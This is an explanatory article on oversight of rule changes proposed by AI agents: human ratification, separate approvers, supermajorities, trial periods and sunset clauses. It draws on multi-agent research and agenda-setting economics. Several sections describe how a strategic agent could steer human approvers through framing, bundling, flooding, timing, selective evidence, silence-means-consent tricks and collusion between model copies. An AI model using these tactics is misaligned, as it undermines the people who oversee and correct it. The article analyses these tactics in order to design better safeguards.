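# Safeguards for Rule Changes Proposed by AI Agents: Human Ratification, Separate Approval, Supermajorities, Trial Periods and Sunset Clauses

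## What does it mean to propose a rule without power to enact it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on its own to carry out a task. Companies and researchers run groups of these agents under rules about what each one may spend, read, change or delegate. In some groups the agents can also propose changes to the rules, while a person, a panel or another agent decides whether a change takes effect. Human institutions have long worked this way. Civil servants draft bills for legislators to vote on, and a company's staff write policies for the board to sign. The arrangement lets an institution use its agents' knowledge without giving them control of the rules. It is less clear how much control it withholds, because whoever drafts a proposal also shapes the choice that the decision-maker faces.

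Suppose a company lets each of its AI purchasing agents spend up to $2,000 per purchase without asking a person. One agent proposes a higher limit, but it cannot raise the limit itself. Five approvers decide whether to raise it.

### Norms, powers and permissions

A norm, or rule, is a statement of what agents in an institution must, may or must not do, or of what counts as a valid act there. "Ask a person before committing more than $2,000" is a norm about conduct. "An order binds the company once an agent has signed it" is a norm about validity. Either kind can be written as a sentence in a policy or as working code. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents write their rules as Python functions, which run automatically every round until someone repeals or amends them.

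Norms about validity create institutional power, which is the capacity to change facts within an institution by a recognised act such as voting or signing. *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (Jones, Artikis and Pitt) gives the examples of officials who can marry two people, validate a will, appoint someone to a post or change a law. A passer-by who spoke the same words would have no such effect. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, connects this with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts and institutional facts. Anyone can observe who is holding an object, but ownership exists only under a set of rules. The purchasing agents' limit, like ownership, is an institutional fact.

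Power, permission and physical ability to do something are three different things. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, explain the difference with a case from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a member to a non-member unless both promise to raise their children in the religion. If a priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the marriage is valid because the priest had the power to create it, but the church may still punish the priest for acting without permission. A priest who is too ill to conduct any ceremony still has the power to marry couples but lacks the physical ability.

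Permission can also exist without power. Artikis models a system in which participants ask a chair for a turn with a shared resource. A participant with a pending request may send another without penalty, but the extra request has no effect. The chair has the power to give the next turn to the best-placed candidate whenever the resource is free, but is not permitted to do so if that candidate has just had three turns in a row. A fourth turn would be valid, but the chair would be sanctioned for granting it.

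*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich) points out that computer systems generally treat permission to act on a system as the same thing as power to act on it. One of its examples is the command that grants privileges to database users. This confusion matters for rule changes. Suppose the spending limit is a number in a file that the payment software reads, and a purchasing agent can edit the file. Under the rules, the agent has neither permission nor power to change the limit, and its edit creates no valid rule, but the payment software would still let a $9,000 order through. Denying an agent the power to enact rules therefore achieves little unless the designers also remove its practical ability to put a rule into operation.

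A proposer is the agent or group entitled to put a rule change forward. This entitlement is itself a power. In Artikis's model, the system ignores a proposal from an agent that lacks it. The approver is the person, panel or agent whose consent the change needs before it takes effect. Ratification is approval by the holder of final authority, normally a human. So the purchasing agent can oblige the approvers to consider a limit of $6,000, but the limit stays at $2,000 until they consent.

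If the approvers reject a proposal, or an existing rule expires, a fallback rule applies, which economists call the reversion point. It is often the present rule, but it can be different. For example, a company could provide that the agents lose all authority to buy if the approvers have not agreed on a limit by the end of the year. An approver who votes no is voting for the fallback rule, even if no one has mentioned it.

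### Why let agents propose at all

Artikis and Sergot list several good reasons to settle rules in advance and then leave them unchanged. Designers usually have more resources before launch than agents have in the middle of a task. Agents that know the rules from the start can plan to avoid conflicts, and the people who build agents can examine the rules before deciding whether to deploy their agents in that system.

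Rules can stop working well when conditions change. Artikis mentions a sensor network in which many sensors fail, a vote that participants manipulate by voting strategically, and an organisation that runs inefficiently. A cap on consecutive turns that once seemed fair may also leave newcomers waiting too long as more agents join a system. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write more generally that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation".

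Somebody has to notice the failure, and the agents may be the best placed to do so. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, name four circumstances in which an agent might ask for a change:

- following the current rules leads to a conflict;
- breaking a rule keeps coming out as the rational choice;
- the agent has found a rule that would work better;
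- a prohibition blocks a more efficient way of reaching a goal.

Morris-Martin and colleagues argue that an agent working under the rules may well see a problem developing long before an outside observer does. For example, a purchasing agent whose main supplier has raised its minimum order to $2,100 runs into the problem on the first morning. The argument comes from a position paper and has no measurements behind it, but it is hard to fault on this limited point. They are more doubtful that the same agents could draft the remedy, because ordinary participants lack the domain knowledge and don't know the system's history, so their framework leaves the drafting to specialised agents.

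*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) offers some quantitative support for letting agents propose rules. In its experiment, groups of six language-model agents played a repeated public goods game. Each round, every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by a factor *m* and shared equally. Some groups played under a fixed constitution, which an automated search had found for *m* = 1.5 and which told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who gave less. Other groups started with no rules, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. The researchers scored each group on a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60.

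| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents wrote | Fixed constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| *m* = 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| *m* = 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At *m* = 0.75 every token in the pool loses value, so the order to contribute everything is a mistake, and the fixed constitution falls from best to worst. The agents could see the multiplier and adjusted their rules to it. But groups with no constitution also beat the fixed one, and the agents' own rules improved on having no constitution by only 0.023. Most of the loss came from keeping an outdated rule, which suggests that an agent's most useful proposal may often be to repeal a rule.

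The same experiment gives a reason not to leave the decision to the agents. Across thirty runs in three environments, groups that wrote their own rules never proposed punishing free riders, although punishment was central to the constitution that did best at *m* = 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to the groups' reluctance to make rules that punish their own members. That is an interpretation, and all the runs used a single model, but a group that votes on its own obligations has an interest in keeping them light.

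Existing projects differ in how much rule-making power they give AI agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town where any agent at the town hall can draft a proposal to add to the rules, reallocate shared resources or penalise a particular agent. A proposal passes if 70% of the eligible agents present approve, so the agents can both propose and enact rules. *Claude’s Constitution* is near the other end of this range. Its list of authors includes "several Claude models", but the document sets out Anthropic's intentions, and it is Anthropic that intends to revise it.

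### Five safeguards

A rule change starts with a draft, followed by a decision. If it passes, people find out what it does during an early period, and it sometimes comes up for renewal at a later date. Each of the five safeguards acts mainly on one of these stages.

When an institution separates proposing from approving, an agent that drafts a rule has no vote on it. The approver can be another agent. It could technically even be a second copy of the same model, though that might not serve the safeguard's purpose.

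Human ratification applies at the decision stage. A change has no force until a person or human body with final authority approves it, no matter how many agents have agreed to it. Morris-Martin and colleagues think human ratification may be preferable where a system deals directly with people or could do catastrophic harm.

A supermajority threshold also acts on the decision, by requiring a share of votes larger than half, such as two thirds or four fifths, to pass a change. With five approvers, a simple majority is three votes and a four-fifths majority is four. The higher threshold makes every change harder to pass, including good ones.

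A trial period applies a new rule for a limited time, say ninety days, so that the approvers can judge its effects before they make a final decision. The trial is useful because it produces information that nobody had when the rule was proposed.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the approvers approve it again. Unlike a trial, which comes before the final decision, a sunset clause can apply to a rule that the approvers have already adopted in full. The practical effect of expiry depends on the fallback rule that takes over.

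### The strategic proposer

Any of these safeguards would work tolerably well if the proposer drafted the best rule it could, described it neutrally and submitted it when it was ready. A strategic proposer instead chooses the content, wording, order and timing of its proposals to get the outcome it prefers. It can influence the outcome in seven ways, none of which requires a vote.

| Lever | What the proposer chooses | In the purchasing case |
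|---|---|---|
| Content | The rule itself | Which limit to ask for |
| Wording | How to describe the rule | "Raise the spending limit" or "stop delays to routine orders" |
| Bundling | What to join together in a single vote | A higher limit in the same package as a fraud check that every approver wants |
| Volume | How many proposals to send, and how long to make them | Forty small amendments in a week, one of which moves the limit |
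| Order | Which proposal comes first | An exemption for regular suppliers, then a general increase to match it |
| Timing | When to submit | The morning after a late order stopped a production line |
| Control of alternatives | What else the approvers can vote on | $6,000 or no change, with no vote on $4,000 |

Procedures that look neutral can give a proposer more influence. Morris-Martin and colleagues have their drafting agents take requests one at a time in order of arrival and queue the rest. This keeps the drafters from being overwhelmed, but a participant who sends forty requests makes everyone behind them wait, unless the framework's filter removes some of those requests. A proposer has the most control over the alternatives when approvers may vote only on what that proposer, known as an agenda setter, puts forward.

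None of this requires malice or lying, so a safeguard that catches only false statements would miss most of it. Artikis notes that an agent may seek a rule change to satisfy its own private goals, and those goals can be as innocent as finishing a task sooner. The purchasing agent may be right that each pause for a signature delays an order. It can say only true things about delays and say them on the day when the approvers are most annoyed about one, much as human department heads do at budget time. The agent need not even have a plan, because if its developers reward it whenever a proposal passes, training could favour whichever wording gets through. It also need not have wants in the human sense, since an agent counts as preferring a high limit if its choices tend to push the limit up.

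### The purchase-limit example

In the purchasing case, suppose the current limit is 2, with amounts in thousands of dollars. This limit stays in force if the approvers reject a proposal, so 2 is also the fallback rule.

The five approvers' ideal limits are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each approver prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The approver at 5, for instance, would choose a limit of 4 over a limit of 7. This simplifies by treating a limit that is too high as just as bad as one that is too low by the same amount, whereas real managers might well fear an expensive mistake more than a delay. All five want a limit above 2 and disagree only about how far above. The proposing agent has no vote and wants the limit as high as possible.

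## How do agent systems separate proposing from approving?

In the purchasing example, one agent proposes and five approvers decide. Most systems researchers have designed divide the work further, because someone also has to draft the rule, call a vote, announce the result and put the rule into effect. A designer can give each of these tasks to a different participant or give several to the same one.

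### Artikis's dynamic protocols

Artikis gives one of the most exact divisions, using the system in which a chair grants turns with a shared resource. The designers fix a core of rules permanently and make the rest adjustable. In the example, agents can adjust three components:

- how the chair picks the next user: at random, in order of request, with priority for a particular type of use, or with priority for agents that have no sanction against them;
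- how many turns in a row one agent may have: 3, 6 or 9;
- whether the agent holding the resource may use it for anything, or only for the purpose it stated when it applied.

These options combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete sets of rules, which Artikis treats as points in a space with one dimension for each component. Agents cannot write their own rules and can only propose moving from the current point to another, so the designers can use an automated reasoning tool to examine every possible outcome before launch. Artikis excludes three of the points as incoherent, because they give priority to agents that state a particular use and then let those agents use the resource for something else. No agent has the power to propose these three, which leaves 20 alternatives to whichever set of rules is in force.

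A language-model agent that writes rules in ordinary sentences has no such boundary. The purchasing company could recover some of the protection by having its agent pick from a short list of limits instead of drafting a policy.

Level 0 of the protocol is the sharing of the resource. Level 1 is a vote on changing the rules of level 0, and level 2 is a vote on changing the voting rules of level 1. Designers can add more levels. The top level has no adjustable components, so nobody inside the system can change its rules.

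A change to the rules of level 0 can take up to five separate acts:

1. **Propose.** Any ordinary participant can do this, as long as no vote on the same level's rules is already running. The chair cannot.
2. **Second.** Another participant must support the proposal, or it lapses.
3. **Object.** Any participant can object, which starts a debate followed by a vote.
4. **Vote.** Only participants with no sanction against them have a vote.
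5. **Declare.** The chair counts the votes, and the rule changes when the chair declares the motion carried.

The ban on voting by sanctioned agents keeps rule-breakers from rewriting the rules they broke. It also excludes the agents with the most direct experience of a bad rule and gives whoever imposes sanctions some influence over who votes. Artikis lets designers choose whether the ban is permanent or temporary.

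Artikis also limits how far a proposal may lie from the present rules, in order to favour gradual change. The designer ranks the options within each component, so that each set of rules becomes a list of numbers, and then picks a way to measure distance. The worked experiments use a weighted sum of differences:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *wᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *p* and *q* are the present and proposed rules, and the weight *wᵢ* is larger for components that matter more. Suppose all weights are 1, and the caps of 3, 6 and 9 turns have ranks 0, 1 and 2. Raising the cap from 3 turns to 9 is then a distance of 2. A maximum distance of 1 forbids making this change in one step but allows it in two.

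The limit restricts which changes agents are permitted to propose, but not their power to propose them. A proposal that goes too far is forbidden, and the agent that made it may face a penalty, but it still becomes the rule if it passes. The same is true of a further condition that a proposal must be expected either to meet a set minimum of system performance or to improve on the present rules.

Artikis's example run shows how little such a penalty can achieve. Two of six participants are waiting for the resource and want the chair to choose at random instead of in order of request, which might get them a turn sooner. One of them proposes this change, although it would make the system perform worse. The proposer is sanctioned and loses its vote. The motion still passes by three votes to two, because the group had earlier lowered the required majority from three quarters to one half, and the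 chair then gives the next turn to the proposer's ally. A penalty deters a proposer only if the proposer would lose more from it than it would gain from the new rule. Important limits are safer as conditions on the power to propose, which is how Artikis treats the three incoherent points.

### What two allies can do with silence

If another agent seconds a proposal and nobody objects, it takes effect without a vote. This saves time on uncontroversial changes, and many human assemblies handle routine business the same way. But it also lets two allied agents in a group of six change a rule if the other four stay quiet, even though the two would lose a contested vote by four to two.

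The allies can make the others more likely to miss a proposal by submitting it while they are busy with urgent work, or by first sending a run of harmless amendments so that they stop reading them. A single objection from anyone forces a debate and a vote, so the proposal passes unchallenged only if all four opponents miss it. If each has an even chance of noticing it, independently of the rest, all four miss it one time in sixteen. Over ten attempts, the allies have a 48% chance of getting at least one proposal through. The odds are much worse for the group if the four are copies of one model that tend to overlook the same things.

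Artikis mentions that designers could oblige agents to object to certain proposals. This would give agents a reason to read them, but the penalty for silence would come after the rule had changed. A stronger remedy is to require explicit approval from someone outside the pair. In the purchasing case, a policy under which a new limit "takes effect on Friday unless an approver objects" would give the agent much of the approvers' power, particularly in a week when most of them are travelling.

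### The Oracle framework

Morris-Martin and colleagues separate requesting a rule change from both drafting and approving it. An ordinary agent sends a request describing the situation and the reason for the change, and may suggest wording if it can. A specialised agent called a synthesiser drafts the rule and has to defend it in a discussion with the other synthesisers, held on a board that ordinary agents cannot read. If enough synthesisers agree, the draft goes to a final decision-maker called the "Oracle".

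In *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, 2020), the Oracle that approves changes can be automated or under human control. Alternatively, software can make a recommendation that takes effect only if a human accepts it. Morris-Martin and colleagues warn that a human Oracle and the system may understand the system's goals differently. Each might then have to prove the other wrong, and the institution could stall without some form of arbitration. This potential for disagreement is partly useful in a safeguard, since an approver who always agreed with the system would have little reason to refuse a change.

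If an approver rejects an agent's request, the agent may receive the reasons and try again. The reasons help an honest agent improve its request, but a strategic agent can also use them to learn which arguments to drop.

Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, built a working version with an automated Oracle. Eight agents tried to explore two rooms under rules the researchers had deliberately made faulty. Two synthesisers revised the rules using a machine-learning program that searches for a change consistent with examples of wanted and unwanted outcomes. The Oracle checked each revision against a record of unacceptable changes. Across four experiments of eight runs each, the system found and adopted a suitable revision in 27 of the 32 runs.

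One experiment shows why the Oracle's final check was useful. Each room had a maximum capacity, and the right revision was to add an exception for meetings, but some attempts proposed deleting the capacity rule altogether. The other synthesisers judge a revision by whether it lets their own agents complete the action in question, and without a capacity rule every agent can. Their vote therefore gave no protection against the deletion, and with two synthesisers in the experiment, only one other could vote on each proposal. The Oracle rejected the deletion because it applied a different standard.

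The faulty proposals came from missing information. A synthesiser has information only about what happens to the agents in its care, and it works from a record of at most seven moments, made up of the action that caused the trouble and up to three moments on either side. The agent asking for the change supplies that record. In the experiments every agent reported honestly, so the gaps were accidental. A strategic agent could try to create such gaps on purpose by reporting only the times a rule got in its way.

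The Oracle as built is hard to persuade because it doesn't weigh arguments, but it can reject only what the writer of its record foresaw. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a human, a team, a higher institution or a learning agent could write the record in future. The choice matters because whoever writes the record holds the real power to ratify. The work has not yet reached full self-government by agents, which *Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) lists as future work.

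### How language-model systems divide the powers

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, studied teams of eight coding agents that share a body of software. When the same problem keeps recurring, a member can propose a rule. One example required a reviewer to check any change to a shared interface against its written description and recent test results. Software first checks that a proposal rests on visible evidence, calls only for actions the system supports and doesn't duplicate an existing rule. It then needs approval, for which Relic has three modes:

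- In automatic mode, the software can supply the required approvals itself.
- In agent mode, every approval must come from a team member.
- In semi-automatic mode, members approve first, but the software can fill in missing approvals once a proposal has waited at least 24 steps.

The main experiments used the semi-automatic mode in runs of 336 steps. Adoption also required at least two supporters, two distinct approvers, three steps of review and a minimum score. Members made 497 proposals in 60 runs with two models, and 405 (81%) became rules at some point.

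The rules seem to have been useful. Across three models, teams that could make rules fully met 19.8% of their requirements, compared with 14.1% for otherwise similar teams that could not. But the experiments compared teams with and without the whole rule-making process, and rules written as code with rules written as prose. None of these comparisons isolates the approval step, so we cannot tell from them whether it stopped any bad rules. The high adoption rate is also hard to interpret, because the approvers may have been lenient or the software's checks may already have removed the poor proposals.

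Relic's waiting rule resembles Artikis's rule about silence. It is meant to keep a busy team from being stuck with proposals that nobody has dealt with, but approvers' inattention may also help a strategic proposer get a change through. An institution can avoid deadlock without this risk by making proposals lapse after 24 steps and letting proposers resubmit them.

The groups studied by Niranjani and colleagues do not separate proposing from approving. The six agents that propose amendments also vote on them, without debate. Abstentions don't count, so the proposer's own vote would be enough to pass an amendment if the other five abstained.

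In 29 of 30 runs, the groups' final rules included penalties for contributing too little, but no group told its members to spend their own tokens on punishing free riders. The groups wrote the penalties as if the system would apply them. Under one rule, low contributions would be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the simulation adjusted them. Agents read the rule and decided whether to comply, so they could all vote for a strict rule without facing a penalty themselves.

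*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more elaborate division of roles for agents that belong to different owners. The system runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Agents debate and vote on rules, which are written as smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger. Ordinary software carries out the work under those contracts. Humans judge what happens and bear the consequences, because every agent can be traced to a responsible owner.

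The contracts have three tiers. Only humans can alter the foundational contracts, which set out the system's purpose and hard limits. Procedural contracts govern how the three branches work, and operational contracts cover particular tasks. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Humans set the rules for evaluating agents, such as how fast reputations change, how much an agent must stake and how many must take part in a vote. A purchasing agent could therefore vote on a task's budget but not change how its spending is judged.

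Ruan and Zhang call this a separation of powers, but agents both propose and approve operational rules. Humans set the outer limits beforehand and deal with the results afterwards, but they don't ratify a rule before it takes effect. Ruan and Zhang intend an automated check to make it impossible to enact a rule that breaches the foundational contracts, whereas Artikis's distance limit would only make a proposal that exceeds it punishable. How much the check achieves depends on how well humans anticipate harmful rules when they set the limits, and the automated Oracle has the same difficulty.

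AgentCity's clerks also have considerable influence. The system provides these agents, which cannot vote or hold a stake. One of them, the Codifier, turns what the voters have agreed into working code. If the code differs from the agreement, the system still runs the code. The ledger is public, so anyone may check, but someone has to be able and willing to read it. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy for now and leave elected clerks and the analysis of hostile ones to later work.

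AgentCity describes a planned experiment to test its design, in which 50 to 1,000 agents draw on a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. The plan was registered in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. The experiment will test whether agents divide up the work, govern themselves with their own rules and act as their owners intend, and whether the arrangement still works with more agents. The paper proposes a detailed division of powers, but its conclusion is conditional on confirmation, and there is little evidence yet on how well the division works.

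### When developers consult their models

AI developers sometimes reverse the roles, with humans drafting the rules and a model commenting on them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the clearest case. Anthropic asked a range of Claude models for feedback on the document and made some changes in response. It has also committed to seeking Claude's views on major decisions that affect Claude, and to developing ways for Claude to register disagreement. None of this gives the models a vote, and Anthropic also runs the training that puts the document into effect.

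Anthropic does not treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes Claude's opinion of it. An objection may be more informative, since the model raises it despite that training. The same reasoning applies whenever one model reviews the work of another with a similar training history.

### When is the separation real?

*Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen (1983), divides decisions into four steps that are useful for comparing these systems. Initiation produces proposals, ratification chooses which to adopt, implementation carries those out, and monitoring measures and rewards the performance of the people responsible. The paper groups initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control.

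Fama and Jensen argue that organisations in which the same people propose and approve decisions tend to survive only when those people bear most of the financial consequences, as the owner of a small shop does. Where managers spend other people's money, lasting organisations have someone else, such as a board of directors, approve and monitor decisions. An AI purchasing agent is an extreme case of a decision-maker spending other people's money, because it loses nothing when the company overpays.

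| System | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artikis | Any participant | Other participants, by silence or by vote | The new rule takes effect on acceptance | Sanctions for forbidden acts |
| Morris-Martin and colleagues | An agent requests, a synthesiser drafts | Other synthesisers, then the Oracle | The system updates its rules | Agents report new problems |
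| Du and colleagues | Team members | Team members, or software after a delay | Software | Logs of use and violations |
| Niranjani and colleagues | All six agents | The same six agents | Each agent's own compliance | No separate monitor |
| Ruan and Zhang | Agents | Agents, within limits that humans set | Software | Human owners |

In four of the five systems, the agents that approve changes come from the same group as those that propose them. Requiring a second agent's approval still helps when a single agent has an odd preference or makes a mistake, but it helps much less when the agents share training, information or interests.

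An approver that shares the proposer's training is likely to miss what the proposer missed. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human readers found equally good. This preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, which makes it less likely that the models simply preferred better work.

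A different brand of model may not solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Neither study dealt with rule changes, and the models in the earlier one are now old, so the size of the effect on an approver is uncertain. The direction of the effect is still a good reason not to count a second copy of the purchasing model as an independent check. If the first copy treated "stop delays to routine orders" as a strong argument for a higher limit, the second probably will too.

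Even an approver very different from the proposer can approve a bad rule change if it sees only the proposer's evidence. If the purchasing agent supplies only a list of twelve orders that arrived late while waiting for a signature, a careful human and a rival company's model may both approve loosening the $2,000 limit, because neither has seen the three fraudulent invoices that the limit caught. An approver needs evidence that the proposer doesn't control, such as the payment records.

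Shared interests are harder to see because everyone's reasoning can be sound. The synthesisers that did not object to deleting the capacity rule correctly applied their test, which was whether their own agents would benefit. If the company judges both the purchasing agent and its approver by how quickly orders go out, both will favour a high limit. An approver that answers for losses from bad purchases has a reason to resist a high limit, though it may also resist changes that would help the company.

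Collusion is a further danger, in which the approver passes a proposal that it recognises as bad. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied this danger in computer programming, where one copy of a model wrote code that might contain a deliberate flaw and another copy checked it. The researchers assumed that the copies might collude, so they combined the check with measures to stop them coordinating. Two copies might coordinate even without exchanging messages beforehand. If each can work out what the other would do in its place, both could treat a slightly unusual phrase in a proposal as a signal.

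Human approvers can collude with proposers too, but they usually have separate careers and reputations to lose. Fama and Jensen cite this as one reason outside directors do not simply side with management. An approver that is a copy of the proposing model has no separate career, and its developer may well retrain or retire the two together.

A company can measure how independent its approver is by mixing a few proposals that ought to fail, such as a $50,000 limit with a plausible justification, in with the real ones and counting how many the approver rejects. It can also check whether the approver decides differently when it doesn't see the proposer's supporting argument. The planted proposals have to look ordinary, because an approver that recognises them as tests could reject them and go on passing the rest.

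## What can a proposer gain when others hold the final vote?

Suppose the company finds five approvers with no ties to the purchasing agent and gives them their own access to the payment records. In any vote, they can still choose only between the agent's proposal and the fallback rule. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much a proposer can gain just from setting that choice, even when nobody lies and no approver makes a mistake.

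### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) pointed out that many spending decisions lack the competition that economic theories of voting had usually assumed. When two candidates each promise a level of public spending, the one closer to the median voter, who has as many people wanting less as wanting more, wins. Both candidates therefore move towards what that voter wants. But when a school superintendent writes a budget, residents vote yes or no, and nobody else can put a different budget on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal called this kind of proposer an agenda setter.

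Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The setter wants the largest budget it can get.
- It knows every voter's preferences.
- It makes one proposal, and everyone votes on it.
- If the proposal fails, a fallback applies that the setter cannot change.

The setter doesn't have to be selfish. A superintendent may sincerely believe that schools matter a great deal to the town, and so value every increase in the school budget.

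Take an approver whose ideal rule is *v*, a fallback *s*, and a proposal *x* that is higher than *s*. The approver accepts if *x* is at least as close to *v* as *s* is. When *v* is above *s*, any proposal between the two passes this test. A proposal above *v* is at a distance of *x* − *v*, while the fallback is at a distance of *v* − *s*, so the approver accepts when

*x* − *v* ≤ *v* − *s*, which is the same as *x* ≤ 2*v* − *s*.

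The highest proposal an approver will accept is as far above the approver's ideal as the fallback is below it. An approver whose ideal is at or below the fallback rejects every increase.

The exact formula depends on the example's simplification that approvers mind errors in either direction equally. Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter gets approved, and usually raises it. This result requires only the weaker assumption that each voter has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction.

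### Solving the purchase-limit example

With the fallback at 2, the formula gives each of the five approvers a ceiling.

| Approver's ideal limit | Highest limit accepted | Vote on a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 7 | 12 | Yes |

Under simple majority the agent needs three votes, so it proposes 8 and the proposal passes. The approver at 5 is indifferent between 8 and 2, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Without that assumption, the agent could propose 7.99 and still get that approver's vote.

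The median approver wanted to raise the limit by $3,000, but the agent gets a $6,000 rise. All five approvers, even the one who wants the highest limit, would prefer a limit of $7,000 to $8,000, but they never get to vote on $7,000. Romer and Rosenthal found the same result in an example where a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred something cheaper.

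The fallback has a large effect on the result:

| Fallback | Highest limit the median approver accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | No change |

Each $1,000 cut from the fallback raises the limit the agent can obtain by $1,000. Ending all authority to buy unless the approvers agree on a limit sets the fallback at 0 and lets the agent get 10, though it may look cautious. The same thing can happen when a rule expires, as discussed in a later section.

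A fallback above 5 also produces no change. If the limit is already 8, most approvers would like to lower it, but the agent will never propose a reduction and nobody else is entitled to propose one.

Replacing the panel with a single human ratifier whose ideal is 5 leaves the outcome at 8, because the panel's result already depended on the approver at 5. But a ratifier with an ideal of 4 ends up with 6, and one with an ideal of 6 ends up with 10, so the outcome moves by $2,000 for every $1,000 difference in the ratifier's ideal.

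### How much the proposer has to know

The agent can be confident that a request for 8 will pass only if it knows the approvers' preferences. Suppose it faces one ratifier whose ideal is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. A request for 6 is sure to pass. A request for 8 passes two times in three and otherwise leaves the limit at 2, so it also yields 6 on average. If the agent knew the ratifier's ideal, it would ask for 6, 8 or 10 accordingly and average 8. Its uncertainty therefore keeps the limit $2,000 lower on average, which benefits the company.

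An agent that can read the records of past approvals could remove much of this uncertainty. Feedback on a rejected proposal has the same effect, especially a comment like "we would have agreed to 7". If the agent can also resubmit freely, it can ask for 10, then 8, then 6, and stop at the first yes. If the ratifier judges each request separately, the agent gets close to the most the ratifier would accept. But a ratifier who expects a lower request to follow can wait for it, so unlimited resubmission helps the agent most when the ratifier doesn't think ahead.

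The model's prediction is also fragile, because at a limit of 8 the decisive approver gains nothing by voting yes and loses nothing by refusing. Even a slight wish to discourage excessive requests would defeat the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal study a single vote, in which an approver gains nothing from a reputation for being firm. But the purchasing agent will be back next quarter, and approvers who have turned down 8 once may well get a request for 6 the next time. The calculated outcome is best read as the most a proposer can expect from approvers who consider each vote in isolation.

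### Evidence from Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a test. Each school district there could raise a certain amount in tax, called its tax base, without asking its voters, and needed a referendum to raise more. The tax base was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. It varied widely between districts, and for many it was zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for a levy every year. Voters had sometimes refused, and schools had shut.

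This is a nearly ideal setting for testing the model because the fallback came from a decades-old accident that no current superintendent could change. If superintendents act as agenda setters, districts with a low fallback should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a higher one, whereas the fallback should not affect spending if budgets follow the median voter's wishes.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that in the first studies, by Romer, Rosenthal and Radu Filimon, equations that included the fallback explained school spending significantly better than equations based on the median voter alone. The effect was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha and colleagues then analysed 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971, allowing for family income, the local cost of an extra dollar of spending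 and the number of schoolchildren per family. They estimated that the threat of closure applied when the fallback was below about $211 per pupil. Proposed budgets were 14.3% higher just below that threshold than just above it.

The voting figures also suggest that districts asked for as much as they could get. A setter who does this should win narrowly, and the average yes vote on a district's first proposal was 53.5%. Had the districts proposed what the median voter wanted, with closed schools as the alternative, they should have won easily, just as a proposal of 5 beats the fallback of 2 by four votes to one in the purchasing example. Ladha and colleagues calculated that asking for an extra $50 per pupil, on a typical budget of $957, would have cut the expected yes vote to 44.6%.

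Other findings fit the simple model less well. A setter with full knowledge would never lose, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Of these, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. The districts also seemed to learn little from defeat. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Above the $211 threshold, proposals rose somewhat with the fallback, whereas under the simple model they should fall. Ladha and colleagues note that either direction is possible when a setter cannot predict who will vote. There is therefore strong evidence that an intolerable fallback helps the proposer, but weaker evidence that every small change in the fallback matters.

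Many districts won with almost the same budget that had just lost. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out as closure came nearer, and that some opponents changed sides. If so, a proposer can gain influence by resubmitting a proposal close to a deadline, even if the proposer learns nothing between the votes.

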